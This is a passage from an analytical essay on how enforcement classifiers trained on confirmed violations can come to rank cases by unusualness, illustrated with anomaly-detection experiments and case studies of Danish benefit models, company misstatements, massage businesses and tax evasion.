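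Whether the assumption suits a particular agency depends on what makes a violation easy to spot. Bekker and colleagues mention positives that get labels because they are "more obviously positive". A claimant whose supposed lodger pays half her mortgage is obvious because the evidence is strong, and if investigators respond to that evidence, the ranking is reliable. A claimant who lives with six unrelated adults in a former chapel may be obvious only because her file stands out. I expect most investigators to respond to both to some degree, in which case the assumption holds only if the strength of the evidence is the dominant influence.

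### Experiments with biased labels

Ye, Chen and Zheng (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Bias in Deep Anomaly Detection*, measured what happens when the labeled anomalies are all of one kind. In one dataset, made up of small grayscale images of ten types of clothing, they treated tops as the normal class. They trained one model, Deep SVDD, on 6,000 images of tops, and a related model, Deep SAD, on the same images plus 600 from one other class, labeled as anomalies. They set each model's threshold to flag 5% of tops, then measured recall, the share of each remaining class that the model flagged. They averaged the results over 100 runs.

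| Test class | Tops only | Tops and labeled shirts | Tops and labeled sneakers |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Shirt | 0.09 | 0.71 | 0.11 |
| Pullover | 0.13 | 0.90 | 0.13 |
| Coat | 0.14 | 0.92 | 0.13 |
| Dress | 0.17 | 0.24 | 0.16 |
| Bag | 0.49 | 0.38 | 0.80 |
| Trouser | 0.32 | 0.07 | 0.31 |
| Boot | 0.92 | 0.29 | 1.00 |
| Sandal | 0.30 | 0.26 | 0.99 |
| Sneaker | 0.55 | 0.12 | 1.00 |

The model with no labeled anomalies caught 92% of boots, which look nothing like tops. After training on labeled shirts, the related model caught 29% of boots but 90% of pullovers. Its score had shifted from measuring how different an item was from a top toward measuring how similar it was to a shirt. Training on labeled sneakers did almost no harm and improved detection of other footwear and bags. Ye and colleagues attribute the difference to shirts looking similar to tops, so that learning to separate those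 two changes the scoring much more than learning to separate sneakers from tops.

How much recall fell depended on the model. With another design, which scores images by how badly a network reconstructs them, labeled shirts reduced recall on boots only from 0.98 to 0.90, but reduced recall on trousers from 0.59 to 0.07. Mixing the labels helped only partly. When half the labeled anomalies were shirts and half were sneakers, Deep SAD caught 95% of boots but 5% of trousers.

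A third experiment is closer to enforcement because its anomalies were attacks on a mobile phone network's radio spectrum. When one kind of narrowband attack was the labeled class, recall on the two narrowband attacks rose from almost zero to over 0.9. Recall on the two wideband attacks fell from 0.99 in the model without labels to 0.38 and 0.50.

Later work found the same effect with color. In *Reimagining Anomalies* (2024), the normal images were red digits and the digit one in any color, and everything else was an anomaly. The researchers trained a classifier with only the blue anomalies as labeled examples. Its detection score on all anomalies was 75, against 98 for an unsupervised version. They also generated altered images to see what changes would make each anomaly look normal to the classifier. The changes made sense for a blue zero but not for a cyan five or a yellow eight, which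 suggests the classifier had learned to detect blueness.

Researchers who design such detectors now test for this directly. *Catching Both Gray and Black Swans* (2022) includes a "hard setting" in which the one or ten labeled anomalies come from a single class and the test set contains only other classes. *Anomaly Heterogeneity Learning for Open-set Supervised Anomaly Detection* (2023) attributes poor results on new kinds of anomaly to methods that treat the labeled examples as all one kind. A test set drawn from the same confirmed cases as the training set would not reveal the problem, because it would contain the same kinds of anomaly in the same proportions.

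These experiments isolate the effect of biased labels, because the researchers knew the true class of every image and there were no undetected anomalies among the tops. Ye and colleagues' labels pulled the model away from general unusualness and toward one kind of anomaly, so the experiments don't show that scores drift toward unusualness in particular. An enforcement classifier drifts toward unusualness when investigators have mostly confirmed unusual cases.

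### Missing facts

A score for violations can come to measure unusualness even without biased detection. Suppose investigators confirm 5% of violations everywhere, so SCAR holds, but the agency has no data on finances. Its file only distinguishes unusual households from the rest. The 84,000 ordinary households and the 12,000 with shared finances therefore form one group of 96,000, with 4,440 violations.

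| What the file shows | Claimants | Violations | Violation rate | Score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Not unusual | 96,000 | 4,440 | 4.6% | 0.0023 |
| Unusual (invented figures) | 4,000 | 560 | 14% | 0.007 |

The score again ranks unusual households first, this time because of a choice made before training about which facts to record or supply. It is correct for the features it uses, and dividing it by c gives the true violation rate of each group. Handling the labels differently cannot improve the ranking, so the only remedy is to obtain the financial data. This problem is likely to be common wherever a rule has elements that leave little trace in the records, as money laundering rules do.

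### Choosing lawful cases by their distance from known violators

Some PU methods treat only the unlabeled cases that look very different from the confirmed ones as lawful. They first pick out these "reliable negatives", then train an ordinary classifier to separate them from the confirmed cases. Bekker and Davis call these methods two-step techniques and list more than a dozen ways to carry out the first step. One takes the unlabeled cases farthest from their nearest confirmed cases. Another fits a model to the confirmed cases and takes the unlabeled cases with the lowest probability under that model, choosing as many as there are confirmed cases.

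The second of these is easy to follow in the invented benefit. With investigators who notice oddness, ordinary households make up 8% of the 251 confirmed cases, shared finances 36% and unusual households 56%. Ordinary households are the least probable type, so all 251 reliable negatives come from them. The classifier then trains on these cases:

| Household type | Confirmed | Reliable negatives | Share confirmed |
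|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Ordinary | 21 | 251 | 8% |
| Shared finances | 90 | 0 | 100% |
| Unusual (invented figures) | 140 | 0 | 100% |

The classifier learns to separate ordinary households from all others. Claimants with shared finances and those in unusual households tie for the highest score because the training set no longer contains lawful examples of either. The first step discarded the 8,400 lawful claimants with shared finances and the 3,440 in unusual households, which the classifier could have used to distinguish the two groups.

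This method would fail even if detection were fair, because distance from known violators is the resemblance score in reverse and has the same fault. With fair detection, unusual households would be the least common type among the confirmed cases, at 11%, and would supply all the reliable negatives. The classifier would learn that unusual households are safe and that ordinary ones are as suspicious as those with shared finances.

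A variant called the spy technique uses the score to decide which unlabeled cases differ enough from the confirmed ones to count as reliable negatives. It hides a few confirmed cases, the spies, among the unlabeled ones, trains a classifier, and selects only the unlabeled cases that score below every spy. Bekker and Davis warn that this needs plenty of labeled cases. With ten spies drawn from the 251 confirmed cases, there is about a 41% chance that none comes from an ordinary household. All the unlabeled ordinary households would then count as reliable negatives, including 819 undetected violators. If at least one spy came from an ordinary household, no group would score below it, and the method would find no reliable negatives.

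Two-step techniques assume that a classifier could separate the classes perfectly and that similar cases tend to belong to the same class. Many of the techniques come from sorting documents by topic, where these assumptions are often roughly true. In the invented benefit, every type of household contains both violators and lawful claimants, so the first assumption fails. In a tutorial on these methods, Bekker and Davis list "what is far enough?" as an additional problem, and He and colleagues object that extracting reliable labels has no theoretical guarantee.

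### Too few confirmed cases

The formula for the score applies to unlimited data, but agencies have few confirmed cases. In *MINT*'s largest dataset, a record of real financial transactions, 1,004 of 1,800,106 accounts carry an anomaly label, or about one in 1,800. When labels are this scarce, chance produces many of the highest scores, especially in small groups.

Suppose 10,000 of the ordinary households have rare combinations of features, with 1,000 different combinations and ten claimants in each. Their violation rate is the usual 1%, and the agency confirms 5% of violations in every group. It will have about five confirmed cases among these 10,000 claimants, probably in five different combinations. A classifier that scores each combination by its own share of confirmed cases gives those five a score of 0.1, nearly seven times the score for shared finances. The other 995 combinations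 score zero. The 12,000 claimants with shared finances cannot reach 0.1 by luck, because their number of confirmed cases would rarely be far from 180.

Rare combinations of features therefore fill both ends of the list, but investigators see only the top. The 45 claimants there stand out mainly because each shares a rare combination with someone who was caught.

Statisticians usually deal with this by pulling the estimates for small groups toward the average. Adding 1,000 imaginary claimants with the average score of 0.0025 to each group lowers the lucky combinations' score from 0.1 to about 0.0035 and hardly changes the score for shared finances. Giving the rare labels more influence does the opposite. *AnoOnly* (2023) reports that repeating the few labeled anomalies during training, a common remedy for scarcity, made a detector worse at finding new types because it fitted the known ones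 too closely. Neither technique addresses detection bias, which remains no matter how many cases the agency confirms.

### Unusualness as an input

Designers sometimes give the classifier a measure of unusualness directly, as a flag or a rarity score calculated by another program. Whether this does harm depends on what other information the classifier has and on who sets the measure's weight.

The rarity score U = −log Pr(x) for the invented benefit, using natural logarithms, is 0.17 for ordinary households, 2.12 for shared finances and 3.22 for unusual ones. If a designer supplies U instead of the household type to a logistic regression, which gives each input a single weight, the predicted risk can only rise or only fall as U increases. It therefore cannot match the violation rates, which rise from 1% to 30% and then fall to 14% across these groups. A rising prediction fits the confirmed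 cases better, so the model ranks unusual households first, even if detection was perfectly fair.

Adding U to a file that already contains the household type is much less dangerous. With fair labels and enough data, a flexible model will give each type its own score, and U will add nothing. But if the labels are biased, U may summarize what caught the investigators' attention, and even a simple model can then learn their habits from that one column.

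A designer can also set the weights by hand, for example by giving three points for an unusual household and two for shared finances. The ranking is then the designer's opinion, and even a large number of good labels won't correct it unless someone compares the points with the results.

### Feedback from the score to the next investigations

Once an agency uses the score to choose its investigations, the score affects the next set of labels. Suppose the agency with the biased file investigates all 4,000 unusual households. It confirms all 560 violations among them, so the detection probability for that group rises from 25% to 100%. When the agency retrains the classifier, the score for unusual households rises from 0.035 to 0.14, while the score for shared finances stays at 0.0075. The ratio between the two scores grows from about 5 to about 19, even though every new label is correct.

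The agency could have avoided some of this by recording the 3,440 households it investigated and cleared. A classifier trained only on investigated cases would then correctly learn that 14% of unusual households break the rules. But it would still learn nothing about shared finances if nobody investigated them.

Revelas and colleagues simulated that second problem for an insurer that records the outcome of every investigation. Each claim had two features between 0 and 1, and its probability of fraud depended on their weighted sum, with a true weight of 1 on each. The insurer first estimated the weights as 2 and 1, then updated its estimates after each of 1,000 investigations. When it always investigated the claim with the highest predicted probability of fraud, that claim always had both features equal to 1. The results for such claims depend only on the sum of the weights, so weights of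 1.5 and 0.5 explain them as well as 1 and 1. Over 50 runs, the estimates settled on wrong values.

An insurer that instead drew claims at random, in proportion to their predicted probability, recovered the true weights. Revelas and colleagues proved that the first insurer may update its estimates as if it had chosen its claims at random, so its calculations were not at fault. It failed because its claims were not varied enough. The researchers' condition for learning the right weights is still a conjecture, supported by the simulations.

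*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models an officer who visits one of two areas each day, choosing each with a probability proportional to the crimes discovered there so far. A visit uncovers a crime 10% of the time in one area and 11% in the other. The paper proves that in the long run the officer always goes to the second area. If the two rates are equal, the eventual division of visits is random and depends on the records the system started with.

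Crimes that residents report enter the record no matter where the officer goes, so they weaken this loop but don't eliminate it. When reports get a tenth of the total weight, Ensign and colleagues' formula sends the officer to the 10% area on 38% of days, although that area has 48% of the crime. When reports and discoveries get equal weight, the figure is 46%. Tip-offs from the public could similarly weaken the loop for a benefit agency, provided that neighbors don't also report people mainly for being odd.

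*Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce* (2021), however, describes an experiment on credit card data in which a classifier learned more from the transactions with the highest predicted probability of fraud than from transactions chosen in other ways. When fraud is very rare, investigators who choose transactions in most other ways spend their time on legitimate ones and find hardly any new examples of fraud. Choosing the highest scores works best when the initial score is roughly right, but it is riskier when a whole type of violation starts near the bottom of the list, as shared finances would if the agency had confirmed no such cases.

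The agency may also use the same investigations to judge the score. *Streaming Active Learning Strategies for Real-Life Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2018) notes that labeling and assessment coincide in card fraud detection, because analysts measure a system's accuracy by the share of its top alerts that turn out to be fraud. By that measure, the biased score for the invented benefit achieves 14%, and the results never show the 30% available elsewhere.

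### When unusualness is the right guide

Defenders of anomaly detection can object that measuring unusualness is fine if violations are concentrated among unusual cases. They are right if rarer types of case always have a higher violation rate, because ranking by rarity then produces the correct order. By Bayes' rule, this condition holds when, from a common type to a rarer one, the type's share of all violators falls by a smaller factor than its share of all cases.

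The condition holds if violators are spread evenly over the possible features. If each of the three household types contained a third of the 5,000 violators, the violation rates would be 2%, 14% and 42%, rising as the household type gets rarer. Some one-class methods assume this even spread, and Bagirov and colleagues note that others assume the unknown class is concentrated where the known data are rare. Either assumption would justify an anomaly score if the known data were lawful cases.

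In the invented benefit example, the condition holds for one comparison and fails for another. From ordinary to unusual households, the share of claimants falls 21-fold but the share of violators falls only 1.5-fold, so ranking by rarity puts the two groups in the right order. From the shared-finances group to unusual households, the share of claimants falls 3-fold but the share of violators falls 6.4-fold, so ranking by rarity puts them in the wrong order. That order would be right only if more than 1,200 of the 4,000 unusual households contained a violator.

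The assumption that violations look unusual is plausible for a stolen bank card, because a thief seldom shops like the owner. It is less plausible for people who know the rules and want to escape notice, since they have a reason to make their records look ordinary. It can also become false over time if violators learn which arrangements attract investigators and avoid them.

An agency cannot check the condition from its confirmed cases alone. The 21, 90 and 140 confirmed cases in the biased example could have come from investigators who favored unusual households, where the violation rate was 14%. They could also have come from investigators who found 5% of violations in every group, in a country where 70% of unusual households and 15% of those with shared finances broke the rules. In that second country, ranking unusual households first would be correct. Both countries would have identical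 files and the same total of 5,000 violations, so the agency would need other information, such as how its investigators chose their cases.

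## Benefit fraud, false accounts and illicit massage businesses

Agencies seldom publish how their investigators chose the cases that became labels, so outsiders have to rely on whatever documents and test results become public. These include material on Danish benefit controls, models of company accounts, a model of American massage businesses and Chinese tax models. In Denmark, the designers of one model deliberately chose to target unusualness. In the studies of accounts and massage businesses, the researchers' own tests suggest that a score can also come to depend on the identity of businesses in the training data.

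### Denmark's "Really Single" model

Denmark pays extra child allowance and a pension supplement to single people. Udbetaling Danmark (UDK), the public authority that pays them, uses a model it calls "Really Single" to look for recipients with an undeclared partner. Amnesty International's *Coded Injustice* (2024) describes the model using interviews with officials and partly redacted documents that UDK released on request. In 2019, UDK had up to 60 algorithms for fraud detection and other purposes, and the documents cover four.

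The legal category is imprecise. Under its guidelines, UDK counts two people as cohabiting if they share a household, could marry each other, and have the financial and practical advantages of a couple who split the bills and the housework. But the guidelines also state that there are "no fixed boundaries" and that people can be cohabiting without being in a relationship. UDK takes addresses and marital status from the population register, and floor areas and room counts from the buildings register, but neither register shows who pays the bills or does the housework.

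The model's known inputs include marital status, income, whether the recipient has lived with a partner, how long she has lived in the area and in Denmark, and a "housing score" based on the home's size and number of rooms. A chart of the inputs' influence also lists an "atypical resident score". Amnesty International judges that the housing and residency inputs have a lot of influence, but UDK blacked out how it calculates these inputs.

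The method is an isolation forest, a standard anomaly detector. It divides the recipients at random points on randomly chosen inputs, again and again, until each one stands alone. People with rare values end up alone after only a few splits. The usual score is

2^(−h/m)

where h is the average number of splits needed to isolate this recipient and m is the average for a dataset of that size. Someone who needs the average number of splits scores 0.5, and someone who needs half as many scores 0.71. The formula contains neither y nor s, so the score would be the same if nobody had ever confirmed a violation.

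The designers therefore built unusualness into the score. A designer's choice of input or method does not prove that a classifier learned to measure unusualness, so the Danish model should not count as an example of one that started with confirmed violations and drifted. Some uncertainty remains because Amnesty International calls the model unsupervised in one chapter and supervised in another. Isolation forests normally train without labels, but UDK may have used past cases to choose or adjust the inputs.

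UDK also gives a reason for treating at least one input as evidence of fraud. According to its documents, income helps to find people who earn so little that they could hardly manage alone, which is a sensible reason to suspect a hidden partner. But an isolation forest scores rare values at both ends as more unusual, so an exceptionally high income also raises the score unless UDK transforms the input first.

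#### Lawful households that the model could flag

A model like this is likely to flag people who live alone in a large home and people who share a small one with many others. An official gave the example of 20 adults registered in a two-room flat. Amnesty International cites a 2022 study by Liversage and Rytter, which found that 3% of older people in the Danish majority lived with their children and grandchildren, compared with 14% of Arab elders, 22% of those from Turkey and 41% of those from Pakistan. Whether such a household counts as rare therefore depends heavily on which population it is compared with.

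These percentages show who is exposed, not whom the model flagged. UDK refused to release the data that Amnesty International needed to compare error rates between groups. The report's most vivid cases come from interviews and have no established link to the model. After 46 years of marriage, a man whose wife had moved to a nursing home got a letter from his municipality suggesting that they register as separated. In a case from before UDK existed, a divorced couple lived on different floors of the same building, shared a car and ate together twice a week with their three children. A former head of Denmark's citizens' service thought they had separate households, but he had to argue the point with his own staff. They disagreed about what the rule means, so better statistics would not have settled the matter.

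UDK did release one result. Of the Really Single cases its control unit opened in 2023, 54% turned out to be legitimate and 46% did not. That 46% is almost certainly far higher than the share investigators would find among randomly chosen recipients, and it is the best argument for UDK's approach. But it doesn't measure the model's accuracy alone, because staff review the flagged cases. It also doesn't measure how many undeclared partners live in households that look ordinary, which would take a random audit.

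Amnesty International concludes that UDK must ensure there are no false positives. No screening method can meet that standard, and Amnesty acknowledges in the same passage that reducing one kind of error risks increasing the other.

UDK rejected the finding that the models' design includes discriminatory structures, but didn't explain why. It replied that a caseworker reviews every case before UDK takes any action, and that its controls are proportionate and lawful. Amnesty International wants Denmark to pause the system until UDK can show that it isn't "social scoring", which the EU's AI Act prohibits. UDK denies that it is. Even if UDK is right, the models count as high-risk under the Act, though Amnesty International says the resulting duties don't apply until August 2030.

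### Other benefit systems

The other three Danish models use confirmed cases to different degrees.

| Danish model | What it looks for | Method | Known use of past cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Really Single | Undeclared partners | Isolation forest | None |
| Unusual Sickness Absence | Suspicious patterns of sick leave | Clustering | None |
| Fictitious Employment | Sham jobs behind maternity claims | Naive Bayes | Training on 25 to 30 cases |
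| Model Abroad | Recipients who have left Denmark | Naive Bayes and random forest | Testing on past investigations |

Fictitious Employment is the best comparison for Really Single because it learns from known frauds and its inputs concern the job itself. They include the length of the contract, whether the employer registered the wages on time, a pay rise just before the period that determines the benefit, and whether relatives own or run the company. Each is at least a plausible sign that the job was not genuine, which is what UDK would have to establish.

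Its weakness is that it was built from few cases, all from 2016. A naive Bayes classifier multiplies one likelihood ratio for each input, as if the inputs were independent, and estimates every ratio from the same few frauds. If 10 of 25 cases share a feature, the true share among such frauds could easily be anywhere from 21% to 61%, even if the 25 are a fair sample. If they came from a single line of inquiry, the model may have learned patterns particular to that inquiry. Amnesty International worries that low earners may be overrepresented for this reason, but it has no data to check this, and the documents contain no performance figures.

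Model Abroad scores the strength of a recipient's ties to other countries relative to other recipients. UDK checked the score against cases it had already investigated and found it useful for narrowing the search. Staff then agreed to concentrate on people with medium or strong ties outside the European Economic Area and, "in the usual way", to pick those with the strangest living conditions. Unusualness therefore affects selection twice, first through the score and then through the staff's choices, and UDK tested the score only on people who had been investigated because of earlier suspicions. UDK replied that citizenship counts for little, and that the model flags only people who also have weak or no ties to Denmark.

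In the Netherlands, an algorithm for detecting childcare benefit fraud used whether a parent had Dutch nationality as an input. Amnesty International's earlier investigation found that it systematically gave higher scores to parents who did not. As in Denmark, the designers had supplied this input. A high weight on nationality could come from biased investigations, a designer's decision or a real difference in error rates, and the scores alone are not enough to tell which.

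Less information is available for Britain. In October 2026 an MP asked how many benefit claims AI or machine-learning models had referred for investigation each year, what proportion investigators upheld, and how the results differed between protected groups. The Department for Work and Pensions answered, in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), that it does not use such models to refer claims "directly" for fraud investigation. That wording does not rule out models that select claims for some other check first, and the answer includes no outcome figures.

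### Misstated company accounts

A financial misstatement is a difference between what a company reported and what accounting standards required. It can be fraud or an honest mistake. Researchers have better data on misstatements than on most areas of enforcement, because public companies publish their annual reports and databases record which ones later proved wrong. However, these labels cover only detected misstatements.

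In *Financial misstatement detection* (2021), Zavitsanos, Mavroeidis and colleagues used two sources to label the same 32,443 reports by American companies. The first was the enforcement releases of the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US stock market regulator, which mainly concern intentional misstatements. The second was Audit Analytics, a database of corrected accounts that also covers errors. The totals were similar, at 421 positives from the releases and 457 from the database, but the trends over time differed. For 1998, the releases yielded 27 positives and the database 11, while for 2008 the figures were 17 and 67. A classifier trained on one source would therefore learn a different category from one trained on the other.

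Many earlier studies had tested their models on equal numbers of misstated and correct reports, sometimes only 38 of each. An equal split makes a model look far more useful than it is. If a model catches 90% of misstatements and wrongly flags 10% of correct reports, nine in ten of its flags are right in a balanced test, but only about one in twelve would be right if 1% of reports were misstated.

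Zavitsanos and colleagues kept the true proportions and the order of events. They trained on three years of reports, tested on the following year, and then moved the window forward. They measured R-precision, which is the share of the R highest-scoring reports that are misstated, where R is the number of misstated reports in the test year.

#### A model that recognized companies

At first, a model trained on the text of management's discussion of the results did much better than one trained on 42 financial figures and ratios. The researchers suspected that the text model was recognizing companies. A misstatement often affects several years of reports, so the model could flag a company's next report because it contained the same company or product names as a misstated report in the training data. To test this, they trained a model on company names alone, and it did almost as well as the one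 trained on the full text.

This is the clearest example of drift in these cases. The model had learned something close to a list of companies already caught, which is an extreme form of the problem with rare combinations of features and few confirmed cases. It had not drifted toward unusualness, because every company's name is equally rare. A list of past offenders has some value because offenders repeat themselves, but it would be useless for finding a company's first misstatement.

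The test also assumed, unrealistically, that misstatements are known immediately, when detection takes two or three years on average. Zavitsanos and colleagues therefore relabeled as correct any misstated report in the training data that the company had not restated by the test year. This removed about 40% of the positive labels. For the 2003 test, only about 50% of the positives from 2002 remained, compared with 70% from 2001 and 80% from 2000. Performance on text fell sharply, and all the models then did similarly badly.

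These percentages show that the probability of detection varies with the age of a report. They are too high, because they leave out misstatements that nobody ever found. Skipping the two most recent years, which have the least complete labels, made the results even worse. The researchers suggest this is because business conditions change, which makes older, better-labeled reports a poorer guide to current ones.

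#### Concentrating on the cases that look lawful

Two of the same researchers returned to the problem with a PU method in *Focused PU learning from imbalanced data*. They adopt the probabilistic-gap assumption, because fraudsters hide their work and honest errors look much like normal entries. Their method therefore makes the classifier concentrate on confirmed misstatements that resemble correct reports. It replaces the usual log loss with focal loss,

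−(1 − p)^γ × log p

where p is the probability that the model gives to the right answer and γ controls how strongly the training concentrates on hard cases. With ordinary log loss, a confirmed misstatement that the model scores at 0.1 costs about 22 times as much as one it scores at 0.9. With γ = 3, the setting in most of the experiments, it costs about 16,000 times as much. The model gains almost nothing by becoming more certain about the obvious cases.

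The researchers first tested the method on 14 fully labeled datasets from other fields, in which 1% to 14% of cases were positive. They hid some of the positive labels, either at random or by favoring positives that were similar to negatives. The second approach left a disproportionate share of the remaining labels on the positives that looked least like negatives, as would happen if investigators mainly caught the odd-looking violations. The results below are for the hardest condition, in which only a quarter of the positives were labeled. They are given as the area under the precision-recall curve, on which a perfect ranking scores 1 and a random one would average about 0.06 here.

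| Method | Labels kept at random | Odd-looking positives favored |
|---|---:|---:|
| Unlabeled cases treated as negative | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| PU Hellinger forest, a rival method | 0.52 | 0.45 |
| Focused PU learning | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| Training with every label | 0.65 | 0.65 |

Biased labels did some damage, but less than one might fear, probably because this bias roughly follows the probabilistic-gap assumption. The experiment did not test a bias toward unusual cases that was unrelated to the strength of the evidence. The paper also proves that uneven detection biases the estimate of the model's error whatever the loss function, so focal loss does not remove this bias.

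The main test used 47,086 annual reports from 2000 to 2014, about 1% of them misstated, with the same realistic delays in detection.

| Method | Unlabeled reports treated as | R-precision |
|---|---|---:|
| Logistic regression with a two-year gap | Correct | 2.40% |
| RUSBoost | Correct | 5.73% |
| Best earlier neural network | Correct | 17.63% |
| PU Hellinger forest | A mixture | 18.22% |
| The same neural network with focused PU learning | A mixture | 19.10% |
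| Boosted decision trees with focused PU learning | A mixture | 19.95% |

An average year has roughly 31 misstated reports. An auditor who read the 31 reports at the top of the best list would find about six of them, compared with about 5.5 for the best earlier method and 0.3 for a random choice. The two versions of the neural network used the same settings, so comparing them gives the fairest measure of what PU learning adds, which is less than half a report a year. The table gives averages over 12 test years with no margin of error, so I would not put much weight on the difference.

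The low figures may understate how well all of these methods work, because an undetected misstatement counts as a mistake if the model ranks it near the top. But some of the score could still come from recognizing companies, since inputs such as total assets and long-term debt tend to change slowly from year to year, and the researchers did not repeat the company-name test.

### Massage businesses that sell sex

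In the United States, some massage businesses are fronts for commercial sex, and some of those hold trafficked workers. In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Shomali, Freeman and colleagues (2026) tried to find these fronts using mobile phone location data, which show when visitors arrive, how long they stay and roughly where they live. Their category includes any massage business that offers commercial sex, and they state that their data cannot distinguish trafficking from voluntary sex work.

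The researchers made the labels themselves by matching phone numbers in advertisements on one website for escorts and other adult services to those of 19,567 massage businesses and spas. This produced 920 matches. No investigator or court had found against these businesses, so a match is weaker evidence than a confirmed case. The paper acknowledges that somebody else may have posted an advertisement without the owner's knowledge.

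Each observation was one business in one week of 2024. The 18,903 weeks in which a matched business advertised were labeled positive, and the 849,639 weeks from businesses that never appeared on the website were unlabeled. The researchers left out the 23,234 weeks in which matched businesses did not advertise because they could not tell what was happening in those weeks. They calculated 28 features, including the share of visits in the evening, the share lasting less than five minutes, the distance visitors traveled and how much the number of visits varied from week to week.

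They then used PU bagging, which draws a random sample of unlabeled weeks, as large as the set of positive weeks, and trains a classifier to separate the two. It does this 50 times with new samples and averages the 50 scores. Most unlabeled weeks are presumably lawful, so an unlabeled week that keeps getting a high score may belong to an undetected illicit business.

#### Why the score may still measure advertising

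Shomali and colleagues warn that an ordinary classifier would learn to separate businesses that advertise from those that don't, and they present PU learning as the way to avoid this. I doubt that bagging does so. With unlimited data and a flexible model, each classifier in the ensemble gives

f₁(x) / (f₁(x) + f₀(x))

where f₁(x) is how common the features x are in advertising weeks and f₀(x) is how common they are in unlabeled weeks. This rises and falls with the ratio of f₁ to f₀, and so does the score that comes from simply treating every unlabeled week as lawful. The two methods therefore rank weeks in the same order. Averaging makes the scores steadier when data are limited, but the detection probability stays in them, and here that is the chance that an illicit business advertises on this one website under its listed phone number. The researchers concede in their discussion that the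 patterns may belong to businesses that advertise there and not to illicit ones in general.

Nobody knows how many illicit businesses the website misses, and the labels are compatible with both a high and a low number. The paper cites an estimate of 9,000 illicit businesses nationwide. If all of them were in the data, 46% of the businesses would be illicit and the label frequency would be about 10%. If the website had caught nearly all the illicit businesses in the data, under 5% would be illicit.

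#### New weeks and new businesses

In the first test, the researchers hid a fifth of the positive weeks among the unlabeled ones. A hidden week outscored an unlabeled week 97% of the time. In the second, they held back every week from a fifth of the matched businesses. A held-back business outscored an unlabeled one only 83% of the time. Part of the drop may come from ranking businesses instead of weeks. But the first test let the model train on other weeks from the same business, much as the text model had trained on earlier reports from the same company.

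The features make this explanation more plausible. The five measures of how steady a business's visits are don't change from week to week, and together they are almost enough to identify the business. The two location features, the area of the surrounding census block group and the county's voting record, don't change either. These seven features account for 71% of the model's measured reliance on its inputs. The location features alone account for 35%, even though they hardly differ between high-scoring and low-scoring weeks. Shomali and colleagues suggest that the location features help the model interpret the same traffic in different surroundings, but they could also just help it recognize a business.

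The second test is the relevant one for an agency looking for businesses it doesn't know about, and its result is still useful. The top 10% of the ranking contained 53% of the held-back businesses, and the top 1% contained 17%. Matched businesses are also spread across the country much like massage businesses in general, so the model is less likely to have mainly learned where the website is popular. But nobody inspected the unlabeled businesses near the top, so the share that is illicit is unknown.

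This model shows little sign of measuring unusualness. Its strongest signal is steady demand, which the researchers attribute to regular customers, and an anomaly detector would not necessarily flag a business for having a predictable week. In high-scoring weeks, 76% of visits last under five minutes and 8% last over an hour, compared with 66% and 22% in low-scoring weeks. These figures compare the top and bottom tenths of the model's own ranking, so they describe what the model scores highly and cannot confirm that illicit businesses behave this way. The data provider also counts every phone within a building's outline, however briefly it is there, so some of the very short visits may be by people who never entered the massage business.

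### Tax evasion and the unknown label frequency

Tax studies have to account for the share of evaders the authority has already found. The Greek study of 550 energy firms relied on the tax authority's own view of how often its detection succeeds. In *RR-PU*, Cao, Ruan and colleagues try to estimate this share, called the label frequency c, from the data. Their method compares the features of identified evaders with those of all other taxpayers, infers how many evaders are in the second group, and then adjusts the estimate while training the classifier.

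They tested it on registration and invoice data from three Chinese regions where every taxpayer was already labeled as an evader or compliant. They hid half of the evaders' labels at random and measured how well each method recovered them. In the dataset where evaders and compliant taxpayers were hardest to tell apart, accuracy rose from 86.7% for the best rival to 90.3%. The chance of ranking an evader above a compliant taxpayer rose less, from 95.1% to 97.4%. The smaller gain makes sense because, under SCAR, ranking taxpayers correctly doesn't require knowing the label frequency.

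Hiding labels at random makes SCAR true by construction. Cao and colleagues justify the assumption by saying that auditors typically select a random subset of taxpayers. But they also describe auditors who rely on their own expertise, whistle-blowers and rules that trigger alerts, none of which selects taxpayers at random. Their experiment shows that the method can recover a category from a random sample of it, but doesn't test scores trained on the evaders whom real auditors caught.

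### The cases side by side

| System or study | Source of labels | Likely selection | Evidence of drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Really Single, Denmark | No known labels in training | Staff choose which flagged cases to open | Unusualness designed in, learned drift not shown |
| Fictitious Employment, Denmark | 25 to 30 fraud cases from 2016 | Unknown | None published, but very few cases |
| Model Abroad, Denmark | Past investigations, used for testing | Earlier suspicions | Relative ties designed in, learned drift only suspected |
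| Company accounts, 2021 | Enforcement releases and restatements | Slow detection, regulator's choice of cases | Strong, but toward company identity |
| Company accounts, 2026 | Detected misstatements | Slow detection | Not tested |
| Massage businesses | Advertisements on one website | Businesses that advertise there | Suspected, toward advertisers and known businesses |
| Tax evasion, China | Fully labeled data, half the evaders hidden | Random, by construction | None, and the test could not reveal any |
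| Tax evasion, Greece | Inspectors' findings | Firms the authority chose to inspect | Not tested |

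## Recovering the category from a fair sample of violations

Suppose investigators are equally likely to uncover any violation, so that the confirmed cases are a fair sample of all violations. Under this assumption (SCAR), a classifier trained on confirmed and unlabeled cases ranks claimants correctly. But the ranking doesn't show where the violations end or how many there are. Whether an agency can work that out depends on how much the recorded features reveal about the legal category.

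### When the features settle the category

The category is easiest to recover when the features determine whether a case is a violation. Suppose a benefit excludes people with savings above €16,000 and the agency has accurate savings figures, but the classifier's designer does not know the limit. The designer has the records of 250 confirmed violators and knows only that the category has the form "savings above some amount". Each possible amount gives one candidate category.

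Liu, Lee and colleagues (2002), in *Partially Supervised Classification of Text Documents*, analyzed a simple rule for this situation, which is to choose the candidate with the fewest unlabeled cases among those that contain every confirmed case. Here the rule sets the limit just below the lowest savings of any confirmed violator. It misses only violators whose savings fall between €16,000 and that figure, on average one violator in 251.

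The rule works because of an identity. Let f(x) = 1 if a candidate category includes cases with features x, and f(x) = 0 if it leaves them out. The candidate's errors are the lawful cases inside it and the violations outside it, which together make up

Pr(f ≠ y) = Pr(f = 1) − α + 2α × Pr(f = 0 | y = 1)

The first term is the share of the population inside the candidate category. The prevalence α is the same for every candidate, so the designer doesn't need to know it to compare them. The last term depends on the share of violations left out, and a candidate that contains a large, fair sample of violations is unlikely to leave out many others. When that term is close to zero, the smallest such candidate has the fewest errors.

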